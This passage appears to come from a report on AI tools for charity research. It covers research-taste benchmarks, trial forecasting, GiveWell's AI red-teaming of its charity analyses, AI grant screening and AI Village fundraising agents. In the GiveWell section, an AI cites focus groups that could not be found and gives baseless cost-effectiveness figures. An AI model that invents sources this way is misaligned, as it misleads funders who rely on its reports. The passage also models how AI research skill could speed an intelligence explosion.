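In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that much smaller models could do similar work. They gathered 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked models which idea in each pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choices reached 71.35%. A foundation might accept that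 loss of accuracy because its staff could question the explanations.

Before training, one of the small models was right on only 20% of two-way choices, where guessing would score about 50%, so many of its answers were probably inconsistent or unusable. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to give consistent, usable answers. The main test also used ideas from the same years as the training pairs, so it is a poor test of predicting new research. Mule and colleagues report that some of the skill carried over to ideas from 2024 or later in other branches of machine learning.

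### Planning a series of experiments

Researchers usually run an experiment, learn from it and choose the next, rather than choosing once between two finished ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 AI models on this process, using eight machine-learning problems they had written themselves and kept secret. They left out another problem they had designed, which was to select web pages in nine languages for training a small language model.

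The AI under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts, who had the same coding assistant and budget. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

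They express taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the AI needs to reach it.

If the expert takes 40 hours and the AI 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the hours used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the recent jump is mostly in how quickly models reach a given result. The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored any gain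 smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature to judge how original 540 of the models' final submissions were. It found no entirely new components in them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

They also measured prediction directly, by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The error is expressed as a multiple of the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score as the prediction gives an error of 0.608, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures. These models can evidently plan a good series of experiments even though they predict individual results only moderately well,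 perhaps because each result lets them correct the plan.

### Proposing experiments and ranking them

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models more freedom than *TasteVal*, in which people chose the problem. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five cheap experiments for each paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. The model set a threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

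Three AI auditors judged the completed experiments, and 194 counted as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, which is better than the 0.240 from giving every experiment the pass rate seen with the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well as the agent that had read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments.

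The rankings were less impressive. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote first was the favourite nearly as often, so the ranking added 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents also tended to favour experiments that would pass, with 47% of their first choices passing compared with 29% of their last choices. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and two of the three auditors were models that also took part as researchers.

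*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a study from November on a broader decision, what a project should do next. It used 80 pairs of options from 19 machine-learning papers. One option was a next step recommended in the paper, and the other was a plausible step from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the recommended step both times for a match, so random guessing would match on 25% of pairs. The eight models, mostly from late 2025, matched on 45% to 67.5% of pairs and chose the other step both times on 15% to 36%.

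These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, because authors may recommend whatever suits their skills or their next grant application, and the other option may be better. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of the choices matched the authors', but this figure isn't comparable with the AI figures because each person saw the options in only one order. The task also has a shortcut, since a program that always picked the option closer in meaning to the project description would have matched the authors in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), more than any model did.

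### Why the tests disagree

*TasteVal* puts the best model ahead of human experts, while *rTaste* gives little sign that models can rank their own ideas. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Agents in *TasteVal* try to improve a single score and see it after every experiment, whereas agents in *rTaste* had to rank all their ideas before seeing any results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four *TasteVal* problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

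Another difference is that the systems that reached 77% were trained on thousands of pairs with known winners, while the models in *rTaste* were not. The *rTaste* task may also have been harder, because five ideas from one agent about one paper are likely to be similar in quality.

The two tests gave broadly similar results on originality. *TasteVal* found no new components, and only about 5% of the experiments in *rTaste* opened a new direction. Current systems seem better at taking sensible next steps than at finding new starting points. None of these tests measures whether AI can pick a problem that turns out to be worth solving.

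### When no result can settle the matter

Much altruistic research has no ground truth, so test designers fall back on human opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. Even on these pairs, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice only an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most models were close to chance, including some that do very well on other tests, but with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

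A foundation should also worry about an AI reviewer that approves too many proposals. If the foundation has ten ideas and money for three, a reviewer that approves nine is not much help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise unsound research plans, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the submissions' review scores. Kanke summarises the finding as a strong bias toward approval.

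*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify, from a short pitch for a study, which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, a small model trained on past publications was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, an average of 31.1% for leading AI models, and 25% for random guessing. In psychology, the best trained model was right 85.5% of the time.

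Journals don't select papers only for how much good the research would do. A study of how to replace torn bednets cheaply in one district might save many lives but appear in a minor journal because it has no interesting theory. A model trained on journal tiers would learn to rate such studies low.

The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes a plan closer to what altruists need. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, wants to compare AI models with its own specialists, who have prioritised over 250 papers for their potential impact. This would test whether AI agrees with people who share the foundation's aims, but not whether those people chose well. Nobody appears to have published even this kind of test for choosing between whole causes, such as child health and pandemic preparedness.

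### Predicting trials in economics and medicine

Randomised trials provide ground truth on what a programme changes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The models couldn't search the web, and the results appeared only after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

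To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation. GPT-6 Astra's median error on the 21 newest papers was 0.053 standard deviations. That would be about 0.2 visits if the number of clinic visits per child had a standard deviation of 4. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Many of the real effects were small, so always predicting zero would have given an average squared error of only 0.040, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra.

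Five of the six models were also well calibrated. Their 80% ranges contained the reported effect 75% to 83% of the time, and their errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider. Vivalt warns that experiments with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

These figures don't show how much the models have learned about the programmes themselves. A model could do well by learning only that school attendance rarely changes much, whichever programme is tried. That wouldn't help the foundation choose between two ways of raising attendance.

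Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, separated the two kinds of knowledge in medicine, using 7,207 registered clinical trials. Each language model predicted the difference between patients who got the treatment and patients who didn't, or who got another one. It then did so again with the treatment hidden. Koyun's measure is

interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment shown ÷ squared error with it hidden).

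On trials with yes-or-no outcomes, Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57% of the error that comes from always guessing the average effect. It removed 46% without knowing the treatment, so most of its apparent success came from the illness, the patients and the type of outcome. Knowing the treatment reduced the remaining error from 54% to 43% of the original, which gives an interventional skill of 1 − 0.43/0.54, or about 0.20.

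Even the 0.20 could partly reflect memory, since the model's training data may have included some of the results. The older Llama 3.1 scored 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, on 217 comparisons that finished after its training data ended. In the other direction, the hidden drug's class could often be inferred from the rest of the description, which makes the measured skill too low. Current models probably have some knowledge of treatments, but the evidence is weakest for the knowledge a foundation would rely on when comparing two programmes for the same children.

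### Which study would change the decision

Vivalt suggests aiming research at questions where AI forecasts are uncertain, especially if the answer could change a policy. This differs from choosing the idea most likely to succeed.

Imagine that bednets would prevent 100 deaths with the foundation's $5 million. The vaccination payments have a 30% chance of preventing 180 deaths and a 70% chance of preventing 50, which averages 89. Without more information, the foundation should buy nets. A trial that revealed the truth about the payments would let it switch when they work, and it could then expect to prevent

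0.3 × 180 + 0.7 × 100 = 124 deaths.

If the trial used a tenth of the money, the figure would be about 112, still better than 100. Now suppose a good AI forecast gave the payments only a 5% chance of working. The same calculation gives 104 deaths prevented before accounting for the cost of the trial and about 94 after, so the foundation should skip the trial and buy the nets.

An accurate forecast of a study's result can therefore save the whole cost of running it, but the agents in *rTaste* ranked highly the experiments that were likely to pass. A foundation using such an agent should ask which result would change its grant, rather than which study looks most promising.

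### The same skill can build stronger AI

A system that chooses good experiments for a charity can also choose good experiments for an AI company, and so far the clearest benefits are in AI research. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, added such a system to an agent that builds machine-learning models. At each step the agent proposed 15 changes. The system compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent tested only the winner.

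Across 20 tasks, each run for 24 hours on one chip, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 equals the best published result. It rose to 0.729 when the system could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Testing every candidate and keeping the best would have scored 0.748, ignoring the compute needed for the extra tests, so the version with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Both versions matched the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. The same model proposed the changes and chose among them, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model.

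This is AI R&D automation, and it could compound if better AI chooses better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The share of runs in which improving taste alone sets off an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but their test doesn't measure how well it chooses problems.

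General evidence on spillover suggests that a project to improve AI systems' research judgment would be hard to confine to charitable uses. In this case, the ability that helps is largely the same one that creates risk, and AI companies have the clean scores and large archives of results that make it easiest to train.

### Steering the labour instead of the skill

Supporters of this work can reply that withholding the skill would achieve little, because AI companies want it for their own research and are already building it. People can still steer what AI systems with this skill work on, whether that is malaria vaccines, AI safety or the next commercial model. Baig and colleagues add that automated safety research may become necessary if automated AI research outpaces efforts to control the risks. Anthropic, for example, has studied whether its models can speed up research on supervising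 AI systems stronger than their supervisors.

People still seem to make these choices. Kanke cites an early 2026 assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. But altruists would mostly depend on the companies' cooperation, as with Forethought's plan to redirect computing time.

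A company may also have to give safety research more computing just to maintain its share of what the company's research achieves. Suppose a company uses 95% of its experimental computing to make models more capable and 5% to make them safer. The balance stays the same if better research taste doubles what every experiment achieves, but if it doubles only what capability experiments achieve, safety's share of the total falls to about 2.6%. The company would then have to give safety about 9.5% of its computing to restore the original share. Uneven improvement of this kind is plausible because AI's research taste looks best where a computer can score the result and worse on safety proposals.

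The reply therefore supports trying to influence how companies use AI researchers, but it is a weak argument for improving research taste in general. A donor who pays for a better way to train research judgment, and publishes it, may help AI companies more than charities. Collecting the results of past trials on bed nets, vaccination and clinic attendance looks safer, because those results could be used to train a model to judge health research but would be of little help in choosing experiments for a stronger AI model.

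## AI reviewers of charity research and grant applications

Before the child health foundation funds bednets or vaccination payments, someone should check the charities' calculations for mistakes. GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, has tried using AI for this and published a frank account of the results. Other funders use AI to review grant applications, where a mistake can lose an applicant the money.

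### GiveWell's experiment

GiveWell spends more than 70,000 staff hours a year reviewing evidence and investigating programmes, and it directs hundreds of millions of dollars. Its staff also "red team" their own research, attacking it to find out how it could be wrong. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* describes this work on its four main recommendations, including a charity that hands out bednets and another that pays parents to have infants vaccinated. Staff don't have time to red team everything GiveWell funds.

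From May to September 2025, GiveWell tested whether AI could do some of the red teaming of its research (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025). At first, it gave a model a published report and simply asked for critiques. Many of the critiques repeated concerns the report had already discussed, or made academic points that wouldn't change the cost-effectiveness estimate.

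After some trial and error, GiveWell settled on three steps. First, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes long reports, summarised the academic literature on a programme in 15 to 20 pages. Researchers then gave a model this summary, GiveWell's own report and internal documents such as notes of calls with experts. They told the model to think of 20 to 30 critiques, check whether GiveWell had already covered each one, estimate how much it might matter, and keep the best 15. They also asked it what someone from the target community would say about why the programme won't work. Finally, researchers who knew the programme decided which critiques deserved more attention.

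GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro for the critiques, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, including 15 minutes to collect documents and run the prompts and about an hour to review the output.

| Programme | Critiques from the AI | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
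| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine for children | at least 15, from three versions of the test | 3 | 0 |
| Bednets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the critiques were useful. Most of the rest reflected misunderstandings of its work or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions. But the 15% includes problems that GiveWell's staff already knew about and had left out of the documents they gave the AI. Excluding the seasonal medicine, for which the total number of critiques is unclear, 14 of about 85 critiques (16%) were worth investigating and only 6 (7%) were new. The other 8 show that the AI can find real problems, but GiveWell would have looked into most of them anyway.

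By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%. It called this a meaningful improvement, but not enough to change how its researchers work. It also didn't expect AI red teaming to lead to major changes in its grants.

### A good critique and an invented source

One of the new critiques concerned GiveWell's model of malnutrition treatment programmes, which relied on children's weight before and after treatment. The AI pointed out that a child's measured weight varies with hydration, time of day and measurement error. Programmes admit children when they measure very low, so some would measure higher the next time even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

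An invented example shows how much it could matter. Programmes often express a child's weight for their height as a score, where 0 is typical of healthy children and each point is one standard deviation. Suppose the average score in a district is −1, and 90% of the variation between single measurements reflects lasting differences between children. The expected score on a second measurement is then

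average + 0.9 × (first score − average).

Without treatment, a child who first measures −3.2 would on average measure −1 + 0.9 × (−2.2) = −2.98 the next time, an apparent gain of 0.22. If the programme discharges the child at −1.8, its records show a gain of 1.4, about 16% of which is not real improvement. The error grows if the programme discharges children as soon as they measure well, because some of those measurements will be too high. Some children would also have truly recovered without help.

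GiveWell agreed that its estimate was probably too high for this reason. It also noted that its model left out benefits besides weight gain, such as antibiotics and medical referrals, which lowered the estimate. It is looking for another way to model the treatment.

The review of water chlorination shows why somebody has to check the AI's sources. The AI suggested that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When GiveWell's staff asked about the focus groups, the AI couldn't support the claim, and a quick literature search didn't find them. The concern was still reasonable, and GiveWell plans to ask local officials and experts about it. GiveWell thinks delaying piped water by even two years could do substantial harm.

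An invented source can do harm even when the concern is sound. A reviewer who believed the focus groups were real might investigate piped water before a problem with better evidence. The AI also gave baseless figures, such as a claim that some problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%". GiveWell thinks this may be because the models couldn't work properly with its large spreadsheets.

### What a useful critique costs

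If a report gets 15 critiques and 15% of them are useful, 75 minutes of work yields 2.25 useful critiques, or one every 33 minutes. If 30% are useful, each useful critique takes about 17 minutes. The five programmes with clear totals needed about an hour of staff time for each new critique.

Finding a new critique can be worth an hour of staff time if critiques occasionally move a lot of money. Suppose staff time costs $100 an hour, and one new critique in a hundred leads a funder to move $100,000 to a programme that does 10% more good. That improvement is worth about $10,000 to the funder, or $100 per critique, which just covers the staff time. The return would be much higher for a funder moving millions, but GiveWell hasn't reported how often a critique changes a grant.

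The calculation also leaves out the months GiveWell spent developing its prompts and the time its staff will spend investigating the critiques they kept. It doesn't show whether AI was the best use of the 75 minutes. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what researchers would have found by spending that time reading the literature themselves, GiveWell replied that it hadn't made a rigorous comparison. Its impression was that AI was worth the time on programmes it had studied less, and it expected a first AI review to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

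The useful share also doesn't measure how many serious problems the AI missed. GiveWell has a little evidence about this from the seasonal malaria medicine programme, which another team spent several weeks red teaming. The AI raised some of the same concerns about monitoring, but GiveWell didn't report what fraction of the team's findings the AI matched. The child health foundation could measure how many problems an AI misses by using its archive of old calculations and known errors.

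### Why AI helped more on syphilis than on bednets

GiveWell's staff found the AI more helpful on syphilis than on bednets because it led them to studies they hadn't read. One concern was that untreated partners might reinfect women treated in pregnancy. GiveWell's model already allowed for reinfection, but the staff hadn't looked closely at how many partners get treatment, and the AI collected figures on this. GiveWell has studied bednets for years, and the AI rarely raised anything about them that the staff hadn't considered.

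This makes sense if the AI works mainly by comparing a report with the published literature, because it would then help most when there are many relevant studies and the report's writers have read few of them. However, the table is only weak evidence of a difference, since both programmes had three critiques worth investigating, and syphilis had two new ones while bednets had one. The AI also missed studies that GiveWell later found in its own review of the syphilis literature.

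The new critique of bednets was good. Better housing may explain some of the fall in malaria that researchers attribute to nets, and 18 of the 23 trials in GiveWell's main source date from before 2000. GiveWell now plans to review whether it adequately accounts for how conditions have changed since then.

### Was the process at fault?

In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026), an outside software developer argues that GiveWell blamed the model for failures of its own process, and describes a replacement that divides the work among several AI agents. One agent splits a programme into narrow topics. Others investigate one topic each, with a note on which data GiveWell uses and which adjustments it has already made. A separate agent checks every factual claim and citation, and another runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to calculate how much the critique would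 change the result. Two more debate whether the critique is valid, and a final agent writes the report.

The developer tried this on water chlorination for about $30 in model fees. The agents produced 31 critiques. Thirty passed the fact check, and 28 (90% of the total) also survived the argument. The developer reports seven new findings, including that people may use chlorine less over time, and no invented citations.

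The 90% isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's staff judged whether a critique was worth their time, while the 90% is the share that passed the developer's own filters. The developer acknowledges that those filters may be too permissive. At least one of the seven findings wasn't entirely new, because GiveWell's AI had already mentioned, without a verified source, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine.

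Commenters also objected that GiveWell's published critiques came from GPT while the developer used Claude, so the improvement might come from the model. The developer replied that any decent model would have done as well, but hadn't tested this. GiveWell had tried its prompts on a few newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, without changing its view of their usefulness, which gives the developer's claim some support.

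The other worry was that the agents had access to GiveWell's answers. The developer replied that the model's training data ended too early to include them and that the fact-checking agent hadn't consulted GiveWell. But the project material included the AI critiques GiveWell had published, so agreement with GiveWell is weak evidence that the agents found the problems independently.

A fair test would run both processes on both models and have GiveWell's researchers rate the critiques without knowing which combination produced them. GiveWell has since built its own system of several agents, most of which act as different critics while others check quality. A GiveWell employee commented on the developer's post that this system works better than the original but gave no figures. This suggests the process was at least part of the problem.

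### Scoring grant applications

Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, applied similar methods to proposals. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes a tool that Nottingham and two colleagues built in a couple of weeks. A grant-maker first chooses criteria, such as the team's expertise or how likely the plan is to achieve the promised result. For each criterion, an AI search tool searches online and returns a score with its reasons. Claude Opus then combines these into an overall evaluation, scored from 0 to 10.

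The criteria can differ between users. One of Nottingham's colleagues cared most about the quality of the team, while Nottingham wanted to consider what else its members could be doing with their time. Users can also ask the AI to look for warning signs, such as a large funder that supported the project two years ago but has declined to renew. This could help small donors, who may otherwise end up funding projects that better-informed funders have turned down.

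Manival's makers calibrated it against their own judgment, writing down their criteria and planning to adjust the tool until it matched their thinking. They also used it to simulate how another grant-maker might evaluate a project, and warned that the real person might disagree. Nottingham reports no test of whether high-scoring projects later did more good, and Manifund doesn't appear to have published one since. She expected the tool to be most useful for pointing out promising projects for people to examine.

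### Copying the funder's taste

Suppose a grant-maker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the good that projects do, and an AI's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the grant-maker's. If the AI's scores add no information beyond the grant-maker's, their correlation with the good that projects do is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A perfect copy of the grant-maker would reach only 0.5. The AI might exceed 0.5 by detecting something the grant-maker misses, but a test of agreement with the grant-maker would count the resulting difference in scores as an error.

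An AI that only copies grant-makers' judgments can still save time, and one that imitates the average of several grant-makers may be more reliable than any one of them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) looked at 2,267 applications to two British research councils and found that experts' scores were not very consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.24 between individual reviewers. Scores from the best of six AI models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores and 0.26 with their average.

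The gap was larger on the panels that made the final selection, where members' scores correlated at 0.38 with each other but only 0.14 with the model's. Panel members probably agreed with each other partly because they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which the model was not given.

Thelwall and colleagues calculated that, given a pair of applications, the model would choose the one that reviewers rated higher on average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidentiality rules limited them to fairly small models that could run offline, and the models saw only two sections of each application, so a leading model with the full text might do better. It would still be imitating the reviewers, and Thelwall and colleagues point out that nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals.

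### People with little online record

Manival can mark applicants down when its searches fail to find information about them. A commenter who tried it was surprised by the low score it gave an applicant they knew. The tool had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although plenty was available.

Other applicants really do have little online. A nurse in a rural district might score 8 out of 10 on four criteria but 2 on track record, because the search finds nothing. Her average would be 6.8, which would rank her below a well-known applicant who scores 7 on everything. If the tool left out the missing score, her average would be 8. That may be too generous, since a missing record is sometimes a bad sign, so the funder should ask her for references before deciding.

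Human grant-makers have a similar bias, because they tend to know people in their own circles. Nottingham hoped that Manival could bring underrated projects to donors' attention. It might do so for an outsider with a good website, but it would help the nurse less.

### Applicants who write for the machine

Applicants can use the same tools as funders. Nottingham suggests they run their proposals through Manival to see what needs clarifying. This helps if they then explain the project better, but they could also keep rewriting until the score rises.

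Suppose an applicant has AI write ten equally good versions of a proposal, and their scores on a ten-point scale vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest will be about 0.8 points above the average, which is enough to outrank many better projects. Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten scores per application, each from a slightly different prompt. Averaging removes some of the luck, but it wouldn't help if the model consistently gives certain phrases higher scores, and applicants would soon learn which ones.

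AI also makes applications easier to write, so funders receive more of them. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications have grown since ChatGPT's launch, with increases ranging from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers think AI played a significant part, though there could be other explanations. More applications give funders more reason to use AI for reviewing, which gives applicants more reason to write for AI reviewers. Funders can resist this by relying less on the written application. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, plans to use checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards.

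### What large funders were doing in 2026

Staff at Coefficient Giving use AI heavily for research. The organization's *How we use AI to speed up our work* describes Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher who has teams of AI agents prepare detailed reports and says he works 5 to 10 times faster. This is one person's estimate of his own speed, and it doesn't show whether the reports led to better grants.

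Other funders use AI to decide which applications deserve a closer look. MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI halved the time without lowering quality. Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant Making*, found that an earlier version, based on GPT-4, was most reliable on objective criteria and helped inexperienced reviewers most. But MIT Solve warns that a persuasive explanation from the AI may lead reviewers to dismiss an unconventional idea with high potential.

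The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to identify biomedical proposals that have little chance of success. According to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications in one round. Two people reviewed those and reinstated 46. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 applications to specialists, who chose 34.

The reinstatements show that the human check mattered, but not whether the 76 rejections were correct. About 5% of the applications that went to specialists won funding. If the rejected ones were just as good, the foundation lost about four projects it would have funded. It could check by sending some rejected applications to specialists. Because few applications win funding, it would have to send about 55, and fund none of them, to be fairly confident that the rejected applications were worse than those that passed.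 That is most of a year's rejections, so the check would probably have to run over several years.

In September 2026 a British research network called CRANE used AI to reject half the applications for cybersecurity grants before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected, and by early October CRANE had promised to reassess every application, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported. Reassessing them probably cancelled out any time the AI had saved.

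UKRI, which funds CRANE, had announced its own plans earlier that month. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) quotes its commitment to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". UKRI's *Improving the funding service* says UKRI will start by comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a safe way to begin because no applicant can lose a grant, but it again tests whether AI matches the funder's decisions.

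Thelwall and colleagues oppose replacing experts in general, but suggest that letting AI decide alone might be acceptable for emergency funding or very small grants. If experts spend a total of five hours on each application at $100 an hour, and a quarter of applicants receive $2,000, the funder spends as much on reviewing as it gives away. A lottery would avoid that cost. AI scores that agree with experts even slightly more often than chance might do better than a lottery, as long as applicants haven't learned to tailor their applications to the AI.

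## AI agents that raise or earn money

The child health foundation will need another $5 million next year. AI agents could try to get it by asking for donations or making profitable trades. Two experimental fundraisers have brought in $1,984 and $510. Companies with AI forecasters have reported much larger trading profits, but that money belongs to the companies' owners.

### Two fundraisers in the AI Village

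The fundraisers took place in the AI Village, an experiment that the charity AI Digest runs to see how AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has a computer with internet access and an email account, and the agents talk in a group chat.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
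| Running time | About 2 hours a day for 30 days | A similar total, by design |
| Charities | Helen Keller International ($1,481) and Malaria Consortium ($503) | Doctors Without Borders |
| Could the public write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Contacting strangers | No approval rule yet | Only with AI Digest's approval |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that it set up the first donation page, sent a press release and ran the only social media campaign that lasted. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before it could post any appeals. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no clear reason until AI Digest replaced it. The agents also spent many hours on progress trackers and documents that nobody needed.

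Viewers in the chat distracted the agents with requests for games and maths lessons, but they also helped. Claude once addressed a thank-you email for donors to an address it had made up, and a person had to point out the mistake.

The 2026 agents were much more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 set a $5,000 goal on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026). Over about three weeks, the agents built a campaign website with 29 pages, two videos, a trivia game about Doctors Without Borders and a poem that would unlock at $500, according to AI Digest's AI-written summary, *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. Seventeen donors gave an average of $30 each.

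### Why the total fell

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the agents raised less money mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. Closing the chat cut the agents off from them, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel once many people used agents at work.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, after a week of interacting with them. Claude Opus joined a blogging platform with 37 writers and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds.

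AI Digest's rules probably made it harder for the agents to raise money. The agents could write freely to other AIs, but they needed approval to contact people who hadn't written to them first or to post on sites meant for people. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that AI Digest approves a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient, which a request for money rarely does. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) that the agents had submitted several plans and were still waiting for answers. A human fundraiser would also have struggled under these rules.

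Too much changed between the two years for the totals to show which agents were better at fundraising. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropology rather than a lab experiment. Chance also matters with so few donors. If donors decide independently, and the standard deviation of their gifts is about equal to the average gift, the total would typically vary by √(2/17), or 34%, from one identical campaign to the next. That variation is probably too small to explain the whole fall, but the smaller audience could explain it.

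A charity could run a better test on its own mailing list by sending an AI-written appeal to 10,000 randomly chosen supporters and a staff-written appeal to another 10,000. If 1% normally give, each version should get about 100 gifts, and the totals would typically differ by about 14 by chance. If the AI appeal brought in 40% more gifts, the difference would usually be too large to attribute to chance. This would measure only how well AI writes to people who already know the charity, but most fundraisers would find that useful.

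### Attention and trust

A fundraiser's total is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who give and the average gift. Better models can make an appeal more convincing, but they don't automatically bring it to more people. Suppose 1,000 people saw the 2026 donation page. If the agents had made it twice as convincing, they would have raised about $1,020. A charity that got the page's original response from a mailing list of 50,000 would raise $25,500.

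Donors also have to trust whoever is asking. The agents relied on the reputation of Doctors Without Borders, and they never handled the money, which went through established donation sites. Several donors left messages expressing affection for the agents. One wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." Such affection is a good reason to give to an unusual experiment, but it won't help much once AI appeals are common.

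AI agents can raise donations more easily from an audience that is already present. *Claude ran a charity at TreeHacks* (2026) describes a food bank at a Stanford programming event, where Claude agents contacted shelters and planned deliveries while a robotic arm sorted the food. Other participants donated more than 100 pounds of food. For the child health foundation, an AI that helps staff write to existing supporters therefore looks more promising than an independent AI fundraiser.

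### What the fundraisers cost

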